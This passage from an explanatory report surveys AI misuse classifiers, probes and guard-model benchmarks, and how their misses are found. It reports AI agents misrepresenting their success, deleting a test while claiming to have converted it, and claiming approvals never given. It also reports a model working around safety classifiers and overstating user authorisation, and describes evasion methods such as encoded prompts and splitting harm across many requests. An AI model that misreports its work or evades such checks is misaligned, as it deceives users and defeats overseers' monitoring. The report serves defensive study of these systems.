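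Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05% for the final one. Compared with the rebuilt system, the drop is just under a third, and the final system refused more than the two systems before it. The announcement also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any real attacks.

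### Is the final system harder to defeat?

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust of the four, since red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. With so few vulnerabilities, luck could explain much of the difference. At the rate of the rebuilt 2025 design, the same number of queries would yield about 3.7:

13 / 695,000 × 198,000 ≈ 3.7

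If vulnerabilities turn up at random at that rate, the chance of finding one or none is e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7), or about 12%. The final system may well be better than the 2025 design, but the result could also be due to chance. The evidence that it is better than the cascade is even weaker. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none would turn up nearly half the time.

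The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat stronger. Together, the three systems that use them had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the 2025 design. If there were no real difference, an advantage at least this large would appear by chance in about one comparison in twenty.

These calculations treat the four tests as equivalent, but the tests differed. The systems protected three different models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants practice questions with grading checklists. These changes should have helped the attackers, but Anthropic also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer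 questions, which gave participants less reason to report partial successes.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. Anthropic therefore reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues also give the usual definition, which requires a universal jailbreak to work on only a majority of the questions. The one vulnerability red-teamers found worked on at least six of the eight, so it would arguably count as universal.

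The bounty programme can also miss attacks that skilled people would find. Nobody in the programme got the cascade to answer all eight questions in full detail, but expert red-teamers outside it found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic designed and graded the tests of its own systems, so its results don't show how the final system would perform against similar experts.

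### Filtering by topic

OpenAI's fast first-stage classifier only sorts messages by topic, which is easier than judging whether they are dangerous. A second, more expensive monitor makes that judgement. Anthropic's first stage looks for harmful exchanges from the start, including jailbreaks. OpenAI extended its biology safeguards to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that either could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

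Suppose a student asks how vaccines work. OpenAI's topic filter should send the question to the second monitor because it is about biology, while Anthropic's probe should let it pass because it isn't suspicious. The student gets an answer either way, but OpenAI's system runs an extra check. Its first classifier has a simpler task, though, because a small model can recognise a question about viruses even when it can't determine whether the answer would be dangerous.

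A topic filter requires more computation when the dangerous subject is also a popular one. Requests for help with a cyberattack resemble ordinary security work and, to a lesser extent, everyday programming, so a cybersecurity filter could send many harmless messages to the second monitor. The filter also fails if an attacker disguises the subject, because the second monitor then never checks the message. The probes that OpenAI runs in higher-risk uses offer some protection against this, because they read the model's activations while it answers and don't depend on how the filter classified the question.

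OpenAI uses a longer cascade internally to detect misconduct by its own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes first, then a model that reviews suspicious cases, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

### Google DeepMind's probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind has developed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now runs such probes in Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of DeepMind's probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes check only the user's side of the conversation.

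Long prompts were the main difficulty. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several large collections of computer code. Training a probe on such prompts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones, so the team wanted designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. A simple average over all tokens failed almost completely. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, its tokens have only 1/9,000 of the weight in the average.

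Using the highest scores in a prompt, instead of the average, keeps the surrounding text from hiding a short harmful request. But a long harmless prompt can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, and any of them could score high by chance. The team's preferred probe therefore averages the scores over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages.

| How the probe combines its scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
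|---|---|---|
| Simple average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens, with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Anthropic's running average also keeps a short harmful passage from being missed in a long text. But Cunningham and colleagues cut their recorded attacks to at most 20,000 tokens when they compared probes, so their results don't show how Anthropic's probe would handle prompts nearly fifty times as long.

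Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. It lets a prompt through if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends it to a full Gemini model to decide if the score falls in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking of these methods is uncertain.

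On this test, Kramár and colleagues counted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. A system can therefore have a low error rate without catching most attacks. Their preferred probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to disguise them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. In conversations that turned malicious over several messages, the probe missed 26% and Flash 14%.

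Anthropic argues for probes on the grounds that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final answer. Its own tests show that the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both. The tests do not show that probes are hard to fool in general, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defense. Their probes covered a different hazard and had no access to the answer, so Anthropic's may hold up better, but Anthropic's claim needs testing against attackers who know a probe is there.

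### Monitoring long tasks

AI agents, which use tools and can work for hours on one task, need more precise monitoring than chatbots. A single session may contain a harmful request, a refusal and a lot of ordinary programming. A system that only flags that a session contains harm doesn't show whether the agent should stop or continue.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI built a probe for this purpose on the company's model, Beam. It updates a small internal memory at every token, so each score reflects what came earlier. They trained it with a version of Anthropic's weighted loss, but divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and had a language model label each chunk separately.

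To test the value of these labels, the team trained similar probes with either a label for each chunk or a single label for the whole session, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one comparison, chunk labels raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.90. Session labels were slightly better for detecting whether a session contained any harm, at 0.96 against 0.95. Anthropic labels whole exchanges, which may be enough for a service that stops the answer, but an agent that should refuse one step and continue with the rest needs chunk labels.

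With a threshold intended to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe flagged 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that the team instructed to act as a classifier, flagged 72.7%. The probe had the advantage of training on more than a million labelled chunks. On single requests outside a longer task, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when the team allowed few false positives.

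The alerts did not always come in time. Across 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe raised its first alert before the first harmful chunk in 10%, during it in 56%, and after it in 28%. In the other 6%, it raised no alert. The team also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded without an alert by the end of the answer fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attackers had developed these attacks without the probe, so they had no chance to adapt to it.

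Alfano and colleagues also measured how much their probe slows a live service. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters, but the service had to hold back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with Beam, the service produced 4.8% less text per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to its own processor cut the drop in text per second to 0.6%, but the service then needed five processors instead of four.

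## How accurate are classifiers, and why do rare hazards make accuracy hard to judge?

A recall figure means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags at the same threshold. A classifier that flagged every message would have a recall of 100%, but it would make the service it protected unusable. One that flagged nothing would avoid disrupting harmless users but would stop no attackers. The threshold determines where a real classifier falls between these extremes.

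### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) measured how much recall a classifier loses as its threshold rises. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label texts safe or unsafe, had it write out its reasoning before each verdict, and tested it on nine public test sets. The first row of the table shows its results at the ordinary threshold of 0.5. For the other rows, the team raised the threshold until the false-positive rate fell to the level shown.

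| False-positive rate | Average recall |
|---|---|
| 15.3% | 76.9% |
| 5% | 46.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 13.8% |

The model's overall accuracy was lower when it gave its verdict without reasoning first. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts, almost three times as many as with reasoning. Which version is better depends on the false-positive rate a service can accept, so a comparison has to set that rate first.

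Reasoning hurts at strict thresholds because it pushes scores towards 0 or 1, even when they are wrong. In one example, the model gave a harmless text a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. To let that text through, a developer would have to set the threshold so high that many unsafe texts would pass too. The reasoning may also often contribute little. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a guard model for text and images changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text when it had to redo its reasoning.

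A fair comparison requires setting each classifier's threshold on the same body of harmless text and keeping it fixed. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, picks the threshold that keeps false positives at or below 1% on held-out data and applies it to every dataset. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat to set thresholds. Classifiers with equal refusal rates on one dataset may not have equal rates on other traffic. The rebuilt 2025 design and the exchange classifier had the same refusal rate on WildChat, but the rebuilt design refused almost twice as many live queries.

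The false-positive rate can also change when the developer updates the protected model but keeps the old probe and threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this case and counts a probe as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half.

### The arithmetic of rare hazards

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, 100 of them hazardous, and its classifier has a recall of 94%, so it catches 94 of the hazardous ones and misses six. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations. The table shows its precision, the share of flags that are correct, at this and other false-positive rates.

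| False-positive rate | Hazardous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 | about 1,000,000 | 0.009% (one flag in 10,600) |
| 1% | 94 | about 100,000 | 0.09% (one in 1,065) |
| 0.05% | 94 | about 5,000 | 1.8% (one in 54) |
| 0.001% | 94 | about 100 | 48% (about one in two) |

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, raising recall from 94% to 100% lifts precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here. A classifier that flags nothing is right 99.999% of the time, while one with 94% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is right 99.0% of the time.

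The figure of 100 is an assumption. Developers can't count the true number directly, because the hazardous conversations that a classifier misses look like all the others. If there were only 10 hazardous conversations, precision at the 0.05% rate would fall to about 0.2%.

Rarity also changes what a score means. Suppose that on a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless texts, 90% of the texts that score 0.9 are hazardous. That score is then nine times as common among hazardous texts as among harmless ones. In live traffic, where harmless conversations outnumber hazardous ones by about 100,000 to one, about nine in 100,000 texts with this score would be hazardous.

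Low precision matters less for blocking answers than for banning accounts or calling the police, because those measures treat the user as a suspect. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, users lose an answer or get one from a weaker model in one of every 2,000 harmless conversations, which many services could tolerate. At 1%, this happens in one of every 100. If a company banned every flagged user in the 0.05% case, about 98% of the bans would hit people who had done nothing wrong.

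The number of flags also determines how much human review is needed. At five minutes per flag, 100,000 flags would keep four people busy for a year, while 5,000 would take one person about ten weeks. With 100,000 flags, a reviewer would read more than a thousand harmless conversations for each hazardous one and would probably stop reading carefully.

A cascade helps because each stage makes hazards less rare in the traffic that reaches the next. If the first stage forwards 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's probe did, and that includes 97 of the 100 hazardous conversations, about one in 5,700 conversations reaching the second stage is hazardous, compared with one in 100,000 at the first.

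How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on the harm from a miss. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a test of language models as content moderators, uses this formula for the average cost per item:

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of items that are harmful, λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the miss rate is 1 minus recall. In Hu's test, OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, while Gemma-2-9B flagged 27.2% and missed 7.5%. If one item in 100,000 is harmful, Gemma is the better choice only when a miss is more than about 37,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would consider a missed insult that bad, but many would consider missed help with a pandemic weapon far worse.

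### Flags, refusals and successful attacks

Developers report several percentages that sound alike but divide by different totals.

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Flag rate | The share of all traffic that the classifier flags |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless traffic that the classifier flags |
| Refusal rate on live traffic | The share of all real requests that the service declines, sometimes including the model's own refusals |
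| Attack success rate | The share of a chosen set of attacks that draw a harmful answer |

When hazards are rare, the flag rate and the false-positive rate are nearly equal. In the example with 5,000 false alarms, they are 0.051% and 0.050%. On a test set that is half hazardous, the same classifier would flag about 47% of the items. In a cascade, the flag rate also depends on which stage is measured. Anthropic's probe flagged about a hundred times as many live queries as the whole system marked for refusal.

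A high refusal rate isn't evidence of good detection. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 AI models the same protein-design tasks, with targets at increasing levels of biological risk, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. It also measured how well each model distinguished between the risk levels, by subtracting the share of harmless requests refused from the share of risky ones refused. Grok 4.20 scored highest on this measure but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

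The attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers chose and what they count as stopping one. It can be lower than the share of attacks the classifier missed, because an attack that gets past the classifier can still fail if the model refuses or gives a useless answer. When Cunningham and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, they counted one as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared. They acknowledge that this may understate the success rate.

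### How open guard models compare

Anyone can download guard models, so outsiders can test them more easily than the classifiers inside commercial services. In August 2026, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues) compared 18 guard models. The team works at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, neither of which made any of the guards.

TRACE has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. The harmless prompts come from WildChat and the unsafe ones from S-Eval, which covers nine kinds of risk and ten ways of disguising a request. Four language models answered the prompts, two of them altered to suppress refusals. All four reason before they answer, so the guards had to judge the reasoning as well as the prompts and final answers. Three other language models labelled each text by majority vote, and people stepped in when those models could not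 cite a passage supporting the label.

Wu and colleagues rank the guards by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Guard model | F1 on prompts | F1 on reasoning | F1 on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
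| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 60.5% | 59.0% | 57.9% |
| **Average of all 18** | **75.8%** | **66.3%** | **70.5%** |

These scores are inflated because unsafe prompts are so common in the test. A guard that flagged every prompt would have a precision of 57%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 73%, which is higher than Llama Guard 4's score. PolyGuard's precision on prompts was 92%, with a recall of 90.4% and a false-positive rate of 9.1%. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, that recall and false-positive rate would produce about 90 hits and 911,000 false alarms, so precision would be about 0.01%.

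Guards with similar F1 scores can also differ greatly in how often they flag harmless content. In *Exstill* (2026), a company compares its own guard with a version of Qwen3Guard. The two guards' F1 scores were within one percentage point of each other on four averages. But on one measure of false alarms, the company's guard flagged 9.8% of harmless items, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate.

TRACE covers crime, hate speech, privacy, cybersecurity and other risks but has no separate category for biological or chemical weapons, so its results may not apply to the hazards that worry developers most.

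### The LatchBio test

LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested six open guards on biology alone in 2026. The tasks in its paper, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, came from a benchmark the company had helped to write. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, for which 14 experts wrote two kinds of task. The routine tasks follow published research. The red-team tasks look like ordinary laboratory work but conceal a hazard in an attached data file, and the hazard becomes clear only after some analysis.

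LatchBio tested the guards on 33 red-team tasks and 40 routine ones. It pasted the data files into the text that each guard read, ran every task three times and took the majority verdict. It gave a biosecurity policy to the two guards that accept written policies, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral (a new model from the French company Mistral). The other guards applied their own categories.

| Guard model | Concealed hazards flagged | Routine research flagged |
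|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest setting | 24% | More than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

A guard that flagged tasks at random would flag hazards and routine research at about the same rate. Of these four, only Llama Guard 4 did better than that. It flagged hazards at a rate 21 percentage points higher than routine research, but with so few tasks, that gap could be due to chance. Qwen3Guard flagged 14 of the 40 routine tasks and WildGuard flagged 11. LatchBio also reports that Nemotron judged about 28% of all tasks correctly, but the figures in the table imply about 52%.

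Shieldstral could not have reliably separated the concealed hazards from the routine tasks at any threshold. Its average score was 0.072 for the routine tasks and 0.005 for the concealed hazards. Given a random hazard and a random routine task, it would score the hazard higher only 41% of the time, compared with 50% for random scoring.

Llama Guard 4 often flagged hazardous tasks under the wrong category. It flagged them mainly as misuse of computer code, probably because the tasks contained scripts and data files. It applied its category for indiscriminate weapons three times to the hazardous tasks and 34 times to routine research. Five of the six guards flagged a project on controlling malaria through mosquito genetics, and four flagged a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suspects that the guards react to the names of diseases.

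LatchBio acknowledges that most of these guards were not trained on specialist biology and that only Llama Guard 4 explicitly lists biological weapons among its categories. The guards also had no tools for analysing a genetic sequence, and WildGuard sometimes responded to one by repeating itself or inventing more of the sequence. LatchBio still argues that guards should handle such tasks, because many AI companies treat biological weapons as a central threat, and that testers should check guards against every kind of threat.

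That is a good answer to anyone who plans to rely on a general guard for biosecurity, but a weaker argument about what classifiers can do in principle. The test shows little about classifiers trained for this job, such as Anthropic's. Its hazards were also deliberately hidden so that a quick reading would miss them, and a guard that failed here might still catch an open request for a weapon. The objection also explains the missed hazards better than the false alarms. Ignorance of biology may explain why a guard misses a dangerous sequence, but it doesn't excuse blocking an Ebola test.

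### Why benchmark scores are unreliable

Many labels in these tests are open to dispute. LatchBio counts every flag on a routine task as an error, but Wintermute and colleagues say these tasks are not perfectly safe and that a developer might reasonably refuse some of them. Qwen3Guard has a separate label, "controversial", for such cases. *Exstill* scores each benchmark twice, once counting these items as unsafe and once as safe, and reports the better result, whereas a live service has to apply one rule consistently.

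Guards also follow different policies. ShieldGemma covers only four kinds of harm, and in Hu's test it missed half of the harmful items, many of which its policy doesn't mention. That gap matters to a company that needs broad coverage, but it doesn't show that ShieldGemma applies its own policy badly. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which introduces a guard for Polish, avoids this problem by judging each guard against that guard's own policy, though it no longer gives every guard the same test. Even then, multilingual guards wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of Polish prompts.

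A guard's scores vary widely between benchmarks because the benchmarks differ in policy and content. Zaratiana and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 88.9% on one set of answers and 42.5% on another. Their own GLiGuard ranked first of seven guards on one set and sixth on another. A developer that picks its benchmarks after seeing the results can therefore make almost any guard look strong.

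Some guards are trained on data that includes the test prompts or similar ones. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuardTrain and included its companion, WildGuardTest, among their benchmarks. Alibaba trained its guard Octopus on S-Eval, the source of TRACE's unsafe prompts, though ten other guards still scored higher on prompts. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small detector got a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data but zero on unseen prompts, where it caught none of the harmful ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a test of ten guards, reports a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts and suggests that overlap between training and test data may be the cause. New prompts may also be harder or of a different kind, so a drop alone doesn't prove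 that a guard memorised the old ones.

A guard can score well without recognising hazards. In TRACE, the harmless prompts come from real users, while researchers compiled the unsafe ones and disguised many of them. A guard that had learned only to tell the two styles apart would score well but fail on a dangerous question in plain language.

Most benchmarks are also too small to measure the false-positive rates that matter for rare hazards. If a classifier flags none of *n* harmless texts, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. For LatchBio's 40 routine tasks, that limit would be more than 7%. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 harmless texts that resemble what people send to the service, and the classifier must flag none of them.

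The hazardous half of a benchmark has a different weakness, which is that its attacks are a fixed list and nobody adapts them to beat the guard under test. The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers could change their approach after every block. PolyGuard's F1 fell from 91.2% to 4.6% on the TRACE prompts that used encoding to hide their meaning. These prompts barely affect its average score, but an attacker who discovered the weakness would use only encoded prompts.

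## Why do classifiers miss hazardous content, and how are the misses found?

Developers often learn about false positives because affected users complain. An attacker who gets past a classifier has no reason to report it, and random checks rarely find misses. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the classifier missed six hazardous ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 0.6% chance of finding any of them. Developers therefore need to know where misses are likely and search there.

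### Distant context and disguised wording

Whether a passage is dangerous can depend on something written much earlier. For example, an answer that gives a temperature and a quantity means little without the message that named the substance. Exchange classifiers solve part of this problem, but conversations that turn malicious gradually remain difficult. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe missed about a quarter of such attacks. The missing context may also be in an attached file that needs expert analysis, as in the LatchBio test.

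Classifiers can miss disguised hazardous content when they have learned what attacks usually look like rather than what they mean. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of commercial detectors on three families of jailbreak and 11 categories of harm. The detectors recognised some known jailbreaks but sometimes caught almost nothing when the disguise was new. They also did badly on harmful questions with no disguise, probably because those questions contained none of the usual signs of a jailbreak. General-purpose language models did much better when the testers asked them whether each question was harmful.

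Those tests used models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7. Newer detectors may do better, but PolyGuard's failure on encoded prompts shows that the problem remains.

### Subjects and languages with little training data

Classifiers also miss hazards in subjects and languages that their training data barely covers, and adding translated English examples may not fix this. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SalamahBench* that Arabic speakers often refer to mental health, religion and honour indirectly. A safeguard trained on translated or synthetic text can miss the harmful meaning or flag harmless text. Arabic speakers also tend to write to chatbots in their regional dialect, while many safety tests use only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language.

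The team collected 8,270 harmful prompts and put each into Modern Standard Arabic and the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan dialects, which made 49,620 prompts in all. It gave them to Arabic language models, including Fanar 2, ALLaM 2 and Karnak 1, and used guard models to grade the answers. Two measures describe what happens when a prompt changes from the standard language to a dialect:

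dialect shift = average attack success rate in the dialect − average rate in Modern Standard Arabic

category deviation = change in the rate for one category of harm − dialect shift

Suppose a model's average rate rises from 10% to 12% in a dialect, while its rate for weapons rises from 5% to 15%. The dialect shift is 2 percentage points, but the weapons rate rises by 10, a deviation of 8 points. Abdelnasser and colleagues found that averages hid changes of this kind. The models kept roughly the same order of safety in every dialect, but a model's result in Modern Standard Arabic did not predict whether a dialect would make it more or less safe, or by how much.

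SalamahBench measures how often language models give harmful answers, not how many hazards a classifier would miss in dialect. But it suggests that a classifier tested only in formal Arabic could have weaknesses that such a test would not reveal. The guards that grade the answers could also miss harm in dialect, which would make the language model look safer than it is. The team therefore compared several guards with human judgements and used the most accurate setup for its main results.

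### Harm spread over many steps or accounts

Suppose an attacker divides a project into 40 requests, each indistinguishable from ordinary science. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% will flag each request about as often as it flags any harmless text. The chance that it flags at least one of them is:

1 − 0.9995⁴⁰ ≈ 2%

The evidence lies in the combination of requests, so judging each one more accurately would not raise this figure. The service has to compare requests over time and, if the attacker uses several accounts, link them.

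Requests have to be stored before they can be compared, but some business customers have agreements that bar the AI company from keeping their conversations. In November 2026 Anthropic released a test version of a tool for these customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

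### Agents whose actions differ from their words

An AI agent can cause harm through the commands it runs, even if its messages look harmless. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025. Suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, and the model carried out most of the operation on its own.

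An agent's account of its work can also be wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real programming sessions. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a software test it could not convert, then said it had converted the full set. Others claimed approval that a reviewer had not given.

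These agents were doing ordinary programming, so the 2% is not the rate at which classifiers miss attacks. But a classifier that checked only the agents' summaries would have been wrong about those sessions, so it must also check the commands and their results. Even then, the agent may interfere with the check. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorised.

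### Conversations that no classifier checked

A classifier can also miss hazards in traffic it isn't connected to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a gap of this kind that had lasted about 11 months.

Anthropic collects feedback on its models from contractors, who talk to the models and rate their answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first released models with its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on the contractors' platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

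The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off blocking, which may be reasonable for staff who need to test a model, but it also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. Afterwards, the only way to find a dangerous conversation was to go back to the original transcripts.

The contractors' employers, not Anthropic, were responsible for vetting them. Anthropic concedes that many of these firms could not have screened out even its lower tier of attacker, someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. It says such a person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

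Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check for misuse in every message people sent through the platforms in those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Other conversations | 62 |

People then read the remaining 62 and found none in which the model had given an attacker practical help. This is good evidence that no contractor openly asked for help with a weapon and got it. It is weaker evidence about disguised requests, because Sonnet 5 can also miss things and a search of prompts may overlook a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

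In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons, but it did not take the contractor platforms into account. In August it revised that assessment for the worse, which the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls a quiet retroactive downgrade. The company now considers the risk low but not negligible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic worries mainly about similar gaps it has not found, and thinks this is the right worry. Mowshowitz would suspect that anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers had gone around them. Anthropic's risk report gives another example, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get unrestricted access to the model Mythos Preview. Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk from that incident to be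 low.

Gaps in coverage limit even a perfect classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 94% of the hazardous conversations it checks, but half of all hazardous conversations take a route it does not cover. Overall recall is then 47%, and a perfect classifier would raise it only to 50%. Attackers who learn of the unprotected route will prefer it, so even a route with little traffic can matter a great deal.

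Gaps of this kind are easier to detect than disguised attacks. A developer can test every route by sending messages that should be flagged and checking that the flags arrive. A lack of false positives is also a warning sign, because a working classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would have flagged about 66,000 of the 133 million exchanges even if all of them had been harmless.

Searches of old records can have gaps too. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic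 then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another incident as serious. These incidents involved a model's own behaviour during tests, not users who got past a classifier, but a search for missed misuse can also overlook cases if it leaves out relevant records.

### Asking the model to assess its own conversations

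Since June 2026, Anthropic has also looked for misses through self-assessment, in which Claude judges each conversation just after answering. The service adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The user sees none of this.

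The method takes little extra computing because Claude has just processed the conversation and the service still holds the results in memory. The Chinese news site ifeng reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that the added computing is under 2%.

The site also says that, for training, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety rules and wrote sample assessments for Claude to imitate. The developers corrected Claude only on the assessment, not the conversation before it, so that it would not learn to copy harmful messages. They then rewarded Claude for using the right format, for correctly identifying harm, its category and subcategory, and any refusal, and for giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

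Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with the verdicts of a stronger model instructed to act as a classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger model classified as potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority. Self-assessment works better in more capable models. According to ifeng, recall at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four model sizes to 96% for the largest.

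Self-assessment also seems to work on subjects missing from its training data. When the developers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, recall on the missing subject barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. A general-purpose model already contains information about fraud, whereas a small classifier may be limited to what it learned from its examples.

Anthropic uses self-assessment to flag accounts for review rather than to block answers. Every night it groups the flags by customer and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to its safety team. ifeng reports that in a test, blocking reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, and attributes this to attackers learning from each block and trying again.

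Grouping conversations by customer also makes false positives easier to manage. If a customer has 50 harmless conversations in a day and each has an independent 1% chance of a flag, the chance of five or more flags is about one in 7,000. A customer with 50 harmful conversations would get about 39 flags at a recall of 78%. In practice, false positives are not independent, because a virologist who triggers one flag is likely to trigger more. An attacker who uses a new account for each conversation would also avoid this check.

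Anthropic has used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other systems had missed. ifeng reports that the company traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single customer and gave the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it exposed a group that was using Claude Code to automate investment scams in which the scammer first befriends the victim.

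### Does self-assessment catch 78% of misuse?

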